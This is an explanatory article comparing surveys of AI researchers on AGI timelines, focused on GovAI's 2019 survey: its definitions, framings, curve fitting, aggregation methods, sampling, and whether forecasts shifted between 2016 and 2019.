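# Independent surveys of AI researchers on when and how AGI will arrive

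## What the surveys ask and how they differ

For more than fifty years, researchers have asked AI specialists when human-level machines will arrive. In 1972, Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series at University College London, and most expected it to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 such surveys.

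These polls are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across the board. Some pollsters ask when it will exist, others whether today's methods can produce it at all. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Academic groups and professional bodies have run others. The results can seem to differ by decades or directly contradict each other, often because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

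### Timeline questions and pathway questions

A timeline question is about when a capability will exist, and people answer it with years or probabilities. For example, in 2019 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, asked machine learning researchers in how many years they expected there to be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that human-level machine intelligence exists.

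Pathway questions are about how AGI might be reached, not when. In the best-known example, published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, respondents were asked how likely it is that scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI. Scaling here means improving AI by adding computing power, data and model size to existing methods, though people dispute how much else the word covers. About three quarters of the 475 respondents thought scaling was unlikely to produce AGI.

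Researchers' views on whether scaling will lead to AGI can't be inferred from their forecasts of when AGI will arrive, or vice versa. A researcher may think that scaling will fail and still expect AGI in fifteen years, because they think somebody will find a better method by then. Another may think that scaling would work in principle but expect the chips and power stations to take until 2070.

Some large surveys also cover other topics. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", in what it describes as the largest international survey of AI researchers to date. The replies show researchers' concerns, but not when they expect AGI or whether they think a particular method will produce it.

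### What counts as human-level

Most timeline surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" or "human-level machine intelligence" instead of AGI. Both are shortened to HLMI, but they don't mean the same thing.

In AI Impacts' 2016 version, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The question is based on one in an earlier poll by Müller and Bostrom, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the team changed the definition partly because they worried that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

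GovAI's 2019 version sets a lower bar. Machines must collectively be able to perform almost all (more than 90%) of economically relevant tasks, each better than the median human paid to do it. This version omits the condition about cost.

Transformative AI is a lower threshold still. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who surveyed conference attendees in 2018, defined it as AI that replaces humans in half or more of economically useful work.

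AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, defines it as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. A definition that required all such work would be much stricter, and one based on cognitive ability would measure something different.

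The same machines can meet one of these definitions and not another. If machines did every paid task better and more cheaply than people, except repairing pipes behind bathroom walls in old houses, HLMI would not have arrived under the 2016 definition, because a single exception is enough to rule it out. It would have arrived under the 2019 definition, since this kind of plumbing is far less than a tenth of all economically relevant tasks. Transformative AI would have arrived long before. If the machines could diagnose the leaks perfectly and lacked only the physical ability to fix them, they would also meet a definition of AGI based on cognitive ability.

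If a robot could repair pipes better than the median plumber but at five times the price, plumbing would count as done under GovAI's wording but not under the 2016 wording. If machines took over all desk work but none of the manual trades, that could easily be half of economically useful work, which would qualify as transformative AI but not as HLMI under either definition.

On wording alone, then, GovAI's question ought to produce earlier dates than the 2016 one. Whether respondents read definitions that closely is another matter.

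### From three answers to a curve

Hardly anyone has a single year in mind for something so uncertain, so pollsters ask each person for three points on a scale of probability. There are two ways to do it. In the fixed-probabilities framing the pollster supplies the probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent supplies the years. In the fixed-years framing the pollster supplies the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and the respondent supplies the probabilities. (A typing error in 2016 turned the 50 into 40 for the HLMI question.)

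People give later forecasts when asked how likely HLMI is within a fixed number of years than when asked when it will reach a fixed probability, although logically both framings should elicit the same belief. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a date put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while the median respondent asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 40 years. AI Impacts and GovAI therefore use both framings, on different respondents, and combine the results.

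Combining them takes two steps. The first is to turn each person's three points into a continuous curve, a cumulative distribution function, which gives for every future year the probability that the event has happened by then. Both groups fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers fix its form: a shape k and a scale θ, here measured in years. If the respondent's points are (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), and F(t) is the height of the curve at t years, then Zhang and colleagues choose k and θ by least squares, which means making the sum

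(F(t₁) − p₁)² + (F(t₂) − p₂)² + (F(t₃) − p₃)²

as small as possible.

Suppose a respondent answers 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%, the median answers from 2016. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 and a scale θ of 25 years, F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/θ)e^(−t/θ), comes close to all three points, giving 12% at 15 years, 48% at 40 and 91% at 100. The fit is not exact because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. The curve also gives probabilities for other years, such as 26% at 25 years. The same procedure applies to fixed-years answers, which are also pairs of a year and a probability.

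The second step merges the individual curves into one aggregate forecast. AI Impacts averages the probabilities from all the respondents' curves for each year. If one person's curve gives 90% for 2050 and another's gives 10%, the average is 50%, which matches neither person's view. Zhang and colleagues take the median of all the shapes and the median of all the scales, and draw the single gamma curve with those two values. They prefer this method because extreme answers affect it less and because there is some evidence that it forecasts better. On their own data the two methods put the 50% point at almost the same year, but the median method gave a steeper curve, so the 10% and 90% points are less reliable than the 50% point.

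Another weakness of the gamma curve, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that it always rises to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent a respondent who thinks that HLMI may never come. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, makes the more general point that both steps involve judgement calls. A headline figure such as "50% by 2060" is the output of a small statistical model, and few respondents, perhaps none, gave that year. A narrow confidence band around the curve doesn't mean that researchers agree, because the band narrows as the sample grows, however widely the individual forecasts vary.

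### The AI Impacts results as a yardstick

The AI Impacts figures are the point of comparison for nearly every other survey of researchers. In 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences took part in the AI Impacts survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that in aggregate they gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans in all tasks within 45 years (by 2061), and of automating all human jobs within about 120 years (by about 2136).

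The 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, puts the 50% point for all tasks at 2047 and for all jobs at 2116. A year earlier, the same questions had given 2060 and 2164. The date for all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

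The 69-year gap between the two 2023 dates is odd, because jobs consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. One known difference is that people who got the jobs question had first estimated automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. Sarma and colleagues describe the jobs question as also requiring economic deployment, but that can't be right, since respondents to that question were also told to consider feasibility, not adoption. GovAI's question is about tasks, so the fair comparison is with the tasks figure, not the much later jobs figure.

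The 2016 survey's 50% point for all tasks is cited as both 2061 and 2058. The second date comes from Zhang and colleagues, who applied their median method to the same 352 people's answers.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends "sooner than we thought", presents the results of a later edition of the survey, from 2024. At the end of October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the project, was still saying they were "coming soon". The dates from the 2023 survey have meanwhile remained the standard reference, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still gave 2047 as the median of the most recent large expert survey.

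### How independent the other surveys are

GovAI's survey, usually treated as a second opinion on the AI Impacts series, shares people and methods with it. Grace and John Salvatier ran the 2016 AI Impacts survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Zhang is the first author of GovAI's paper, and Dafoe is a co-author. GovAI surveyed authors from the same two conferences, used the same two framings and fitted the same family of curves. It also recontacted everyone who had responded in 2016.

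GovAI's survey is independent in that a different organisation ran it, on a mostly new sample and with its own definition, but it is not an independent check on the method. If the 10%, 50% and 90% format distorts people's answers, it will have done so in both surveys, so a close match between the results is weaker evidence than it looks. However, with so much held constant, a change between 2016 and 2019 is easier to attribute to a change in researchers' views.

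The 2018 attendee survey and the AAAI survey are less closely related to the others, with different designers and different questions. But no survey in this field samples opinions formed in isolation, because machine learning researchers read about each other's forecasts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the invitation to its survey also contains links to earlier editions.

The surveys also differ in their sampling frame, the list or place from which they draw respondents. Pollsters who start from a list of conference authors know how many people they contacted and can check whether those who answered resemble those who did not. Both are harder when pollsters survey people who happen to be at a conference. The response rate was 15% for AI Impacts in 2023 and 4% for the UCL survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so the UCL figure comes from another pollster.

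Most of the surveys use a cross-sectional sample, which means they question each person once. A panel survey questions the same people again later, so a shift in the result cannot come from a change in who replied. GovAI used both kinds of sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute built for monthly surveys. Its members have since revisited earlier forecasts, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a wave that included questions about AGI timelines. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In a 2017 survey, the computer scientist Toby Walsh compared the views of AI and robotics experts with those of non-experts.

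| Date | Body or authors | Sampling frame and number of answers | Question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts with academic partners | Authors at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML 2015; 352 | Timeline |
| 2017 | Toby Walsh | AI and robotics experts, and non-experts | Timeline |
| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of AI conferences | Timeline |
| 2019 | GovAI (Zhang and colleagues) | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018; 296 used in the forecasts. Respondents from 2016; 49 matched | Timeline |
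| 2022 | AI Impacts | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML; 738 | Timeline |
| 2023 | AI Impacts (Grace and colleagues) | Authors at six publication venues; 2,778 | Timeline |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | Authors at top AI venues; 1,580 | Timeline |
| 2025 | AAAI | Members of the society; 475 | Pathway |
| 2025 | UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | AI researchers in more than 90 countries; over 4,000 | Open question on worries |
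| 2025–26 | Forecasting Research Institute | Standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, with members of the public | Timeline, repeated |

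## GovAI's 2019 survey of machine learning authors

In the autumn of 2019, GovAI wrote to everyone who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, and asked when they expected HLMI. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2060. How reliable that date is depends on who replied and how GovAI combined a few hundred people's answers into a single curve.

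### Who answered and who didn't

GovAI contacted 2,652 authors and gave them from 16 September to 13 October to reply. The survey also covered ethics, governance and immigration, and took a median of 17.4 minutes. To encourage participation, GovAI raffled one $250 gift card for every ten respondents, according to the companion paper on the governance questions, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021).

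A technical error left some questions out of the survey sent to part of the sample. GovAI sent a corrected survey, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. Some answers therefore came five months later than the rest, but this hardly matters for forecasts measured in decades.

Of the 524 people who responded, Zhang and colleagues kept 296 for the forecasts. They excluded 214 who didn't answer the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities failed to rise over time, and two who typed text where a number should have been. HLMI can't be more likely to exist within 10 years than within 20, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The HLMI curve uses forecasts from 289 people, presumably because the other seven forecast only the survey's nearer-term milestones.

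Zhang and colleagues report a response rate of 20% (524 of 2,652). The governance paper reports 17%, because it divides the same 524 by 3,030 people, including the 2016 respondents whom GovAI recontacted. If the 524 include some of those people, 20% is a little too high. Both figures are higher than the 15% that AI Impacts got in 2023, but only about 11% of authors gave a usable forecast of HLMI.

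A low response rate biases the results only if non-respondents would have answered differently. Their views were unknown but their careers were public, so GovAI looked up a random 446 of them online and compared them with the respondents. The respondents were more junior. A third were PhD students, compared with a fifth of the non-respondents, and 80% worked in academia, compared with 68%. Their average h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and is cited, was 14, compared with 20. The two groups were similar in gender (91% and 89% men), where they worked and where they had taken their first degrees. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of a worrying bias.

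The survey's data offer some support for this. Having too many junior academics in the sample would skew the result if they expected HLMI much sooner or later than senior people in industry, but neither citations nor type of workplace predicted respondents' timelines.

The comparison doesn't show whether researchers who find the question silly were more likely to ignore the email. It also gives no information about the 214 people who responded but gave no forecast, since GovAI counted them as respondents. Some may never have seen the question because they received the faulty version and didn't fill in the corrected one. Others may have thought that nobody can answer it. They make up two fifths of everyone who replied, and any view they shared is missing from the 2060 figure.

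### From 289 sets of answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three answers in one of the two framings, and Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to them.

Adamczewski explains that, for the AI Impacts data, curves are the only way to pool people who answered in years with people who answered in probabilities. Curves are also fairer to forecasters who are nearly right. If somebody gives an event an 80% chance of happening by the end of June and it happens in July, the forecast looks bad when judged against the June deadline but good against the whole curve.

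Three made-up people illustrate the next step. Ana expects HLMI soon, Ben expects it later, and Carl doubts he will live to see it. The table gives their answers, the gamma curve that fits each person, and two ways of combining the three.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Shape | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 years | 20 years | 40 years | 3 | 7.5 |
| Ben | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years | 2 | 18 |
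| Carl | 15 years | 100 years | 330 years | 1 | 144 |
| Median shape and scale | 10 years | 30 years | 70 years | 2 | 18 |
| Average of the probabilities | 10 years | 31 years | 174 years | – | – |

These gamma curves pass within one percentage point of all nine answers. The scale stretches a curve along the time axis, and the shape determines how concentrated it is. Carl's shape of 1 means HLMI has the same chance of arriving every year, in his case about 0.7%. With a shape above 1, the yearly chance starts near zero and grows, so more of the probability falls close to the middle of the curve.

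The median of the three shapes is 2 and the median of the three scales is 18, so under GovAI's method the group's forecast is the gamma curve with those two values, which happens to be Ben's curve.

Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities instead. Thirty years from now, Ana's curve is at 76%, Ben's at 50% and Carl's at 19%, so the group's forecast is 48%, and it passes 50% a year later. The two methods barely differ up to this point. But the average can't reach 90% until Carl's curve reaches 70%, which takes 174 years.

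If Carl multiplies all his answers by ten, so that his 50% point is a thousand years away, the median shape and scale do not change. But under averaging, the group's 50% point moves from 31 to 37 years and its 90% point from 174 to more than 1,700.

GovAI asked 20 people when AI would routinely prove publishable theorems. One respondent's forecast didn't reach a 90% chance until 60,000 years out. That answer raised the mean time to a 90% chance above 3,000 years, while the median was 45 years.

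Using the median also has a drawback, because Carl might be right. A century from now, the median curve is at 97%, even though Carl puts the chance at 50%. The average is just over 82%, which seems a better summary of what the three of them believe.

The method also takes the median shape and the median scale separately, so the two values can come from different people and the combined curve can end up far from the middle opinion. For example, three respondents' curves might have shapes of 2, 3 and 1 and scales of 10, 20 and 150, respectively. Those curves reach 50% after 17, 53 and 104 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 20, and a curve with those values reaches 50% after 34 years, about two decades before the middle respondent's curve does.

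The real answers don't seem to have caused this problem, since averaging gives almost the same 50% date. A third method, which draws a smooth line through the forecasts without assuming a gamma curve, also gives almost the same date.

This agreement matters because GovAI committed to averaging in the pre-analysis plan it filed on the Open Science Framework, and Zhang and colleagues later switched to medians. Readers would have reason to be suspicious if the headline date depended on the switch, but it doesn't, and Zhang and colleagues published both versions.

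There is limited evidence that medians forecast better. Zhang and colleagues rely partly on J. Tidwell's 2017 dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, which found that a few judgements from each forecaster are enough to build accurate curves. But accuracy can only be measured on questions that already have an answer, so this finding may not apply to questions about the second half of the century. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, a study of a related method, reports that medians are better calibrated than averages when the experts are independent and well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. That study takes medians of the probabilities, not of the shapes and scales, and machine learning researchers who read each other's predictions aren't independent. Adamczewski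 chose medians for the 2023 AI Impacts data but rated his confidence that this was an improvement as "very low".

Adamczewski also found a flaw in the fitting step. Least squares counts a miss of five percentage points equally everywhere on the curve, but moving from 50% to 55% is a small change, while moving from 94% to 99% cuts the chance of being wrong from 6% to 1%. The procedure therefore sometimes fits two of a person's answers well and the third badly. One respondent in 2023 gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Fits were very poor for more than 15% of the people he examined. GovAI also used least squares, so some of its 289 curves are probably just as bad. In the 2023 data the errors nearly disappeared when Adamczewski combined everybody's curves, so they probably didn't move the 2060 date much either.

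### No room for "never"

Because gamma curves always climb towards 100% in the end, they distort the answers of anyone who thinks that HLMI may never exist.

Dora, a hypothetical respondent, thinks there is only a 30% chance that HLMI will ever exist. She gives it a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 220 fits these answers well, giving 4%, 9% and 20%. But the curve passes 30% after 78 years, and reaches 50% after about 150 and 90% after about 500. The analysis therefore records Dora as giving HLMI even odds by around 2170, although she thinks it will probably never exist.

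If Dora gets the other framing, she has to say how many years it will take until HLMI exists with 50% probability. She thinks no number of years is enough, so she can't answer accurately. She can either leave the question blank and drop out of the analysis, or enter a very large number.

The statistical fix is simply to multiply the gamma curve by a ceiling, c, which stands for the chance that HLMI ever exists. The pollster would have to ask for c directly, because three answers that stop at 50 years contain almost no information about what a person expects in the very long run.

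Zhang and colleagues think this partly explains why their median curve is so steep. It can't be the whole explanation, because the averaging method starts from the same gamma curves and produces a flatter curve. The problem is worst at the late end, because a date for 90% means little if some respondents would never have gone as high as 90%.

### Even odds by 2060

These are the dates at which the combined curve of the 289 respondents reaches each probability:

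| Probability of HLMI | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2034 | 2041 | 2047 | 2054 | 2060 | 2068 | 2076 | 2088 | 2107 |

The curve is spread over many decades, though people usually quote only the 2060 figure. HLMI has a 5% chance of existing by 2030, 18% by 2040 and 34% by 2050, with a 27% chance that it won't exist in 2080. The dates for 10% and 90% probability are 73 years apart, and the gap would have been wider if Zhang and colleagues had averaged the probabilities.

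Zhang and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate how much the curve depends on which authors happened to reply. They drew 10,000 new samples from their respondents, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the median curve for each sample. The range of results shows how much chance in sampling could have moved the curve. It does not account for the people who never replied or for how a different question might have changed the results.

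GovAI also asked how HLMI would affect humanity in the long run, assuming that it will exist at some point. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes. The median probabilities were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". GovAI gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The mean for that outcome was higher, at 7%, because a minority gave it much more than 2%. Of the 373 people who answered, 11% were certain that the outcome would be good.

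### The wording of the question and where people studied

Zhang and colleagues looked for traits that predict a person's timeline. They report that people given the fixed-probabilities framing had timelines 57% shorter than those given the fixed-years framing, and that people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia had timelines 49% shorter than those who did theirs in North America.

Both percentages are too large. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years until a person's curve reaches 50%, and the coefficient for the fixed-probabilities framing is −0.570. Reading that as "57% shorter" is a common shortcut that works only for small coefficients. Converted back to years, the timelines were e^(−0.570), or about 57%, as long, which is 43% shorter. The coefficient for Asia is −0.472 or −0.495, depending on which other variables the regression includes, so those timelines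 were 38% or 39% shorter.

The standard errors are large enough that the framing effect could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 61%, and the effect of studying in Asia anywhere from 2% to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues also ask anyone who cites these results to mention that none of them is statistically significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. If you test enough traits, a few will look significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter standard. The fullest regression has sixteen predictors, including gender, years since graduation, citations and familiarity with AI safety research. With sixteen tests, the strongest result would need a p-value below about 0.003. The framing effect's p-value is about 0.004, slightly above that threshold, and the Asia effect's is 0.03 or 0.04, far above it. In the regression on people's work and background, only having no recorded answer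 about familiarity with AI safety reached ordinary significance, and this looks like a chance result.

Even so, the framing effect is almost certainly real. GovAI varied the wording as an experiment, so differences between the two groups of respondents probably don't explain it, and the same effect appears in every edition of the AI Impacts survey checked for it. Adamczewski shows that in the 2023 data, the median respondent among those asked for dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, compared with 40 years among those asked for probabilities. It is still unclear why the wording has this effect.

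The evidence for an effect of studying in Asia is weaker. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016, which gives it some support, but the effect can't be separated here from other differences between people who grew up in different places. Zhang and colleagues use where people did their undergraduate degree as a stand-in for nationality and warn that this may misclassify up to 20% of people. It is also a poor guide to where people work now, since 39% of respondents had studied in Asia but only 12% worked there.

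Familiarity with AI safety research made no detectable difference to people's timelines. Nor did how good or bad they expected HLMI to be.

The headline date of 2060 combines answers to two versions of the question, and timelines were 43% shorter among people who had to name years than among those who had to name probabilities. If 2060 lies midway between the two groups in proportional terms, the 50% date would be around 2050 for the first group and in the early 2070s for the second. This rough calculation suggests that a change of wording can move the date by two decades, and it is hard to say which version is closer to what researchers really think. Adamczewski remarks that purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", which seems about right for anything as precise as a single year. Broader statements are less affected, since under either wording the typical respondent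 expected HLMI to take decades and thought it more likely than not this century.

### What a single survey of authors can show

GovAI's list of names covers people who published at two machine learning conferences in one year. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues point out that it may underrepresent people who are less likely to publish there, such as industry researchers who work on products. It also leaves out anyone who studies AI from outside machine learning. The survey is decent evidence of what the people it does cover thought in late 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3. Their expectations are worth knowing even if they were wrong, because they may have influenced what these researchers chose to work on.

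The survey is much weaker evidence of when HLMI will arrive. Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting the middle of the century, and Zhang and colleagues say that leading experts in a field aren't necessarily its best forecasters. Respondents who expected near-term milestones early also didn't reliably expect HLMI early, and the two sets of forecasts had no statistically significant correlation. Each person forecast only a few milestones, which makes a correlation hard to detect, but you would expect some sign of one if researchers had based their HLMI dates on how fast they thought the field was moving.

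GovAI published breakdowns by group but withheld individual answers, because it had promised respondents privacy and the field is so small that a few career details can easily identify someone. Outsiders therefore can't refit the 2019 data with different curves to see what changes, as Adamczewski could with the AI Impacts data, or check how many of the 289 were people like Dora.

Surveying each person once is also a poor way to detect a change of mind, because a different date in a later survey may only reflect newcomers to the field or new wording. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that GovAI had changed many of the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI, which makes the two sets of answers harder to compare. To get around both problems, GovAI asked the people who had answered in 2016 the original HLMI question again.

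## Whether researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2019

A survey's date can move by several years when different people reply, even if nobody changes their mind. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia collectively put HLMI 30 years away, while those who took theirs in North America put it 74 years away. If a survey reached equal numbers of both groups and everyone gave their group's figure, the average would be 52 years. If two thirds of the people in the next survey had studied in Asia, the average would fall to about 45 years.

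The real samples shifted slightly in this direction. Among respondents whose university was known, a third of the 2016 sample and 39% of the 2019 sample had studied in Asia. This would have made the 2019 date a little earlier, and it could have hidden a small shift toward later dates.

A panel avoids this problem because it compares each person's answers with their earlier ones. But it leaves out newcomers, who may change the field's overall opinion even if nobody changes their mind, and many people don't reply the second time.

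### The 49 people who answered twice

GovAI wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 (24%) replied. Only 49 of those 84 had given usable HLMI forecasts that GovAI could match across both years. Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, since about a quarter of the 2016 respondents had received the question about automating all jobs instead.

Each of the 49 got the same definition and framing as in 2016. Of those who replied, 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't reply. That may be why the panel's original forecast was a little later than the full sample's (2062 instead of 2058). The imbalance makes the panel unrepresentative of the field, but its two sets of answers can still be compared.

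| Panel forecast of HLMI | 2016 answers | 2019 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2037 | 2042 |
| 50% chance | 2062 | 2076 |
| 90% chance | 2105 | 2134 |
| Chance by 2050 | 31% | 18% |

The panel gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 46 years when surveyed in 2016, and within 57 years when surveyed in 2019. If the predicted date had stayed the same, the 2019 figure would have been 43 years.

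### How much 49 people can reveal

If nothing had really changed, the "2016" and "2019" labels on the forecasts would be interchangeable. In a randomization test, a computer shuffles the labels at random, redraws the two group curves, measures the gap between them, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

Zhang and colleagues measured both the area between the curves from 2019 to 2080 and the greatest vertical distance between them, which was about 19 percentage points. The p-values were 0.10 and 0.11. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

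This is weak evidence that the panel changed its mind, but the panel is too small for the result to count as evidence that opinion held steady. A simpler test, counting how many of the 49 moved their date later, shows why. If opinion hadn't shifted, about half would have done so. The result would be significant only if at least 32 moved in the same direction. If 60% of all the 2016 respondents had pushed their dates back, a test on 49 of them would detect the shift only about a quarter of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift, about 70% of researchers would need to have moved the same way. GovAI's tests work differently, but the sample is just as small.

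Zhang and colleagues cite the panel's non-significant result as support for their conclusion that forecasts were stable. Using the result this way goes too far, because a panel this small could easily miss a real change of a decade or more.

The 14-year shift also comes almost entirely from one of the two framings. Among the 27 people who had to name years, the median answer for a 50% chance went from 47 years to 40, or from about 2063 to 2059. The 22 people who had to name probabilities became much more doubtful:

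| Median probability of HLMI | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 2019 | 1% | 4% | 10% |

Someone who hadn't changed their mind should have given slightly higher probabilities in 2019, because "within 20 years" reached 2039 instead of 2036. Separate tests of the two framings gave p-values of 0.86 for the people naming years and 0.026 for the people naming probabilities. Running two tests lowers the threshold for significance to 0.025, which the second result just misses. A real change of mind should also have shown up in both groups, since the 2016 survey had assigned the framings at random.

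Even if the 22 people did become more doubtful, the figure of 14 years is unreliable. Their median probability for 40 years was only 10%, so the fitted curves had to extrapolate a long way to reach 50%. These people did report lower probabilities, but the later date comes mostly from that extrapolation.

### The two separate samples

The forecast from the much larger separate samples hardly changed, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 survey. The randomization tests gave p-values of about 0.6, so you would expect a difference this small by chance.

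However, GovAI's new respondents had the looser definition of HLMI, which should have made their dates earlier. If they took that into account, their unchanged date means that researchers expected slower progress than in 2016, as the panel did. The panel's date was four years later than the full sample's in 2016, when everyone answered the same question, and 16 years later than the new sample's in 2019, when the panel had the stricter definition. The difference in definitions may explain much of the wider gap, though nobody tested this by giving both definitions to comparable people.

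The 2022 survey by AI Impacts is a better comparison because it used the original definition with a new sample. Its 50% date was almost the same as in 2016, so if researchers did become more pessimistic by 2019, the change was either small or had reversed by 2022, two years after the release of GPT-3.

### Nearer milestones

GovAI also asked about narrower milestones, such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee. Each respondent forecast three of them. Eighteen of the milestones came from the 2016 survey, and for 13 of these, the 2019 respondents gave an earlier date for a 50% chance of success than the 2016 respondents had.

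The forecast for when AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29.3 years earlier, the largest shift. The forecast for writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved 24.7 years earlier, and the one for routinely proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals moved 11.9 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models such as BERT, released in 2018, may have influenced the bestseller forecast.

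GovAI had made the milestones harder to reach. In 2016, respondents predicted when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. In 2019, respondents predicted when each would be "achieved and made public", which is easier for an outsider to check. A lab can't achieve a milestone before it is feasible, and it may never try. A researcher who thinks that a laundry-folding robot will be feasible in 2024 but that no lab will finish one until 2027 would answer 2024 to the first question and 2027 to the second.

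Someone whose views hadn't changed should therefore have given the same date or a later one in 2019, so the new wording might well explain a later date but can't explain an earlier one. All five milestones that moved later did so by less than four years, and a lab could easily need that long to build and publish something that was already feasible. They were also the five that the 2016 respondents had expected soonest. By late 2019 some of those dates had passed or were about to, and anyone who thought the milestone was still unmet had to choose a later date.

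Some descriptions changed as well. In 2016 the novel or short story only had to be good enough for the bestseller list, while in 2019 a novel had to reach it, which makes the move to an earlier date even more striking. Assembling LEGO sets became easier, because GovAI allowed specialised robots, which the 2016 survey had ruled out, and this may be why that date also moved earlier. The descriptions of the Putnam and theorem milestones stayed the same.

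### How solid the shift is

An earlier date in the 2019 survey does not make it certain that beliefs have changed, though Zhang and colleagues write that it does. It would if the wording were the only difference, but GovAI also changed the years in the fixed-years framing. The 2016 survey asked for probabilities within 10, 20 and 50 years, and GovAI asked for them within 1, 5 and 10, so ten years was the shortest period in 2016 and the longest in 2019. If people spread their answers across whatever range they get, they will give ten years a low probability in the 2016 survey and a high one in GovAI's.

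The evidence that AI researchers changed their minds between 2016 and 2019 is mixed. The median probability of reaching a milestone within ten years was higher in 2019 for all 18 milestones, but some of the increases are hard to believe. For writing a good history essay, it rose from 25% to 85%, even though GovAI had replaced the high-school essay with a ten-page college essay. Among respondents who had to name a year, whose question format was the same in both surveys, the median answer for the essay went from 7 years to 10. Their median dates moved earlier for only seven of the 18 milestones, after allowing for the time between the surveys.

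The count of 13 also depends on GovAI's median method. With averaging, only seven of the 18 dates moved earlier. The table shows eight of the milestones under both methods.

| Year of 50% chance | Median method, 2016 | Median method, 2019 | Averaging, 2016 | Averaging, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 2060 | 2031 | 2050 | 2032 |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 2059 | 2034 | 2050 | 2035 |
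| Publishable theorems | 2056 | 2044 | 2060 | 2042 |
| Top-40 song | 2039 | 2031 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2035 | 2028 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Beating testers at all Atari games | 2034 | 2024 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Folding laundry | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | 2026 |
| Phone banking | 2022 | 2026 | 2025 | 2026 |

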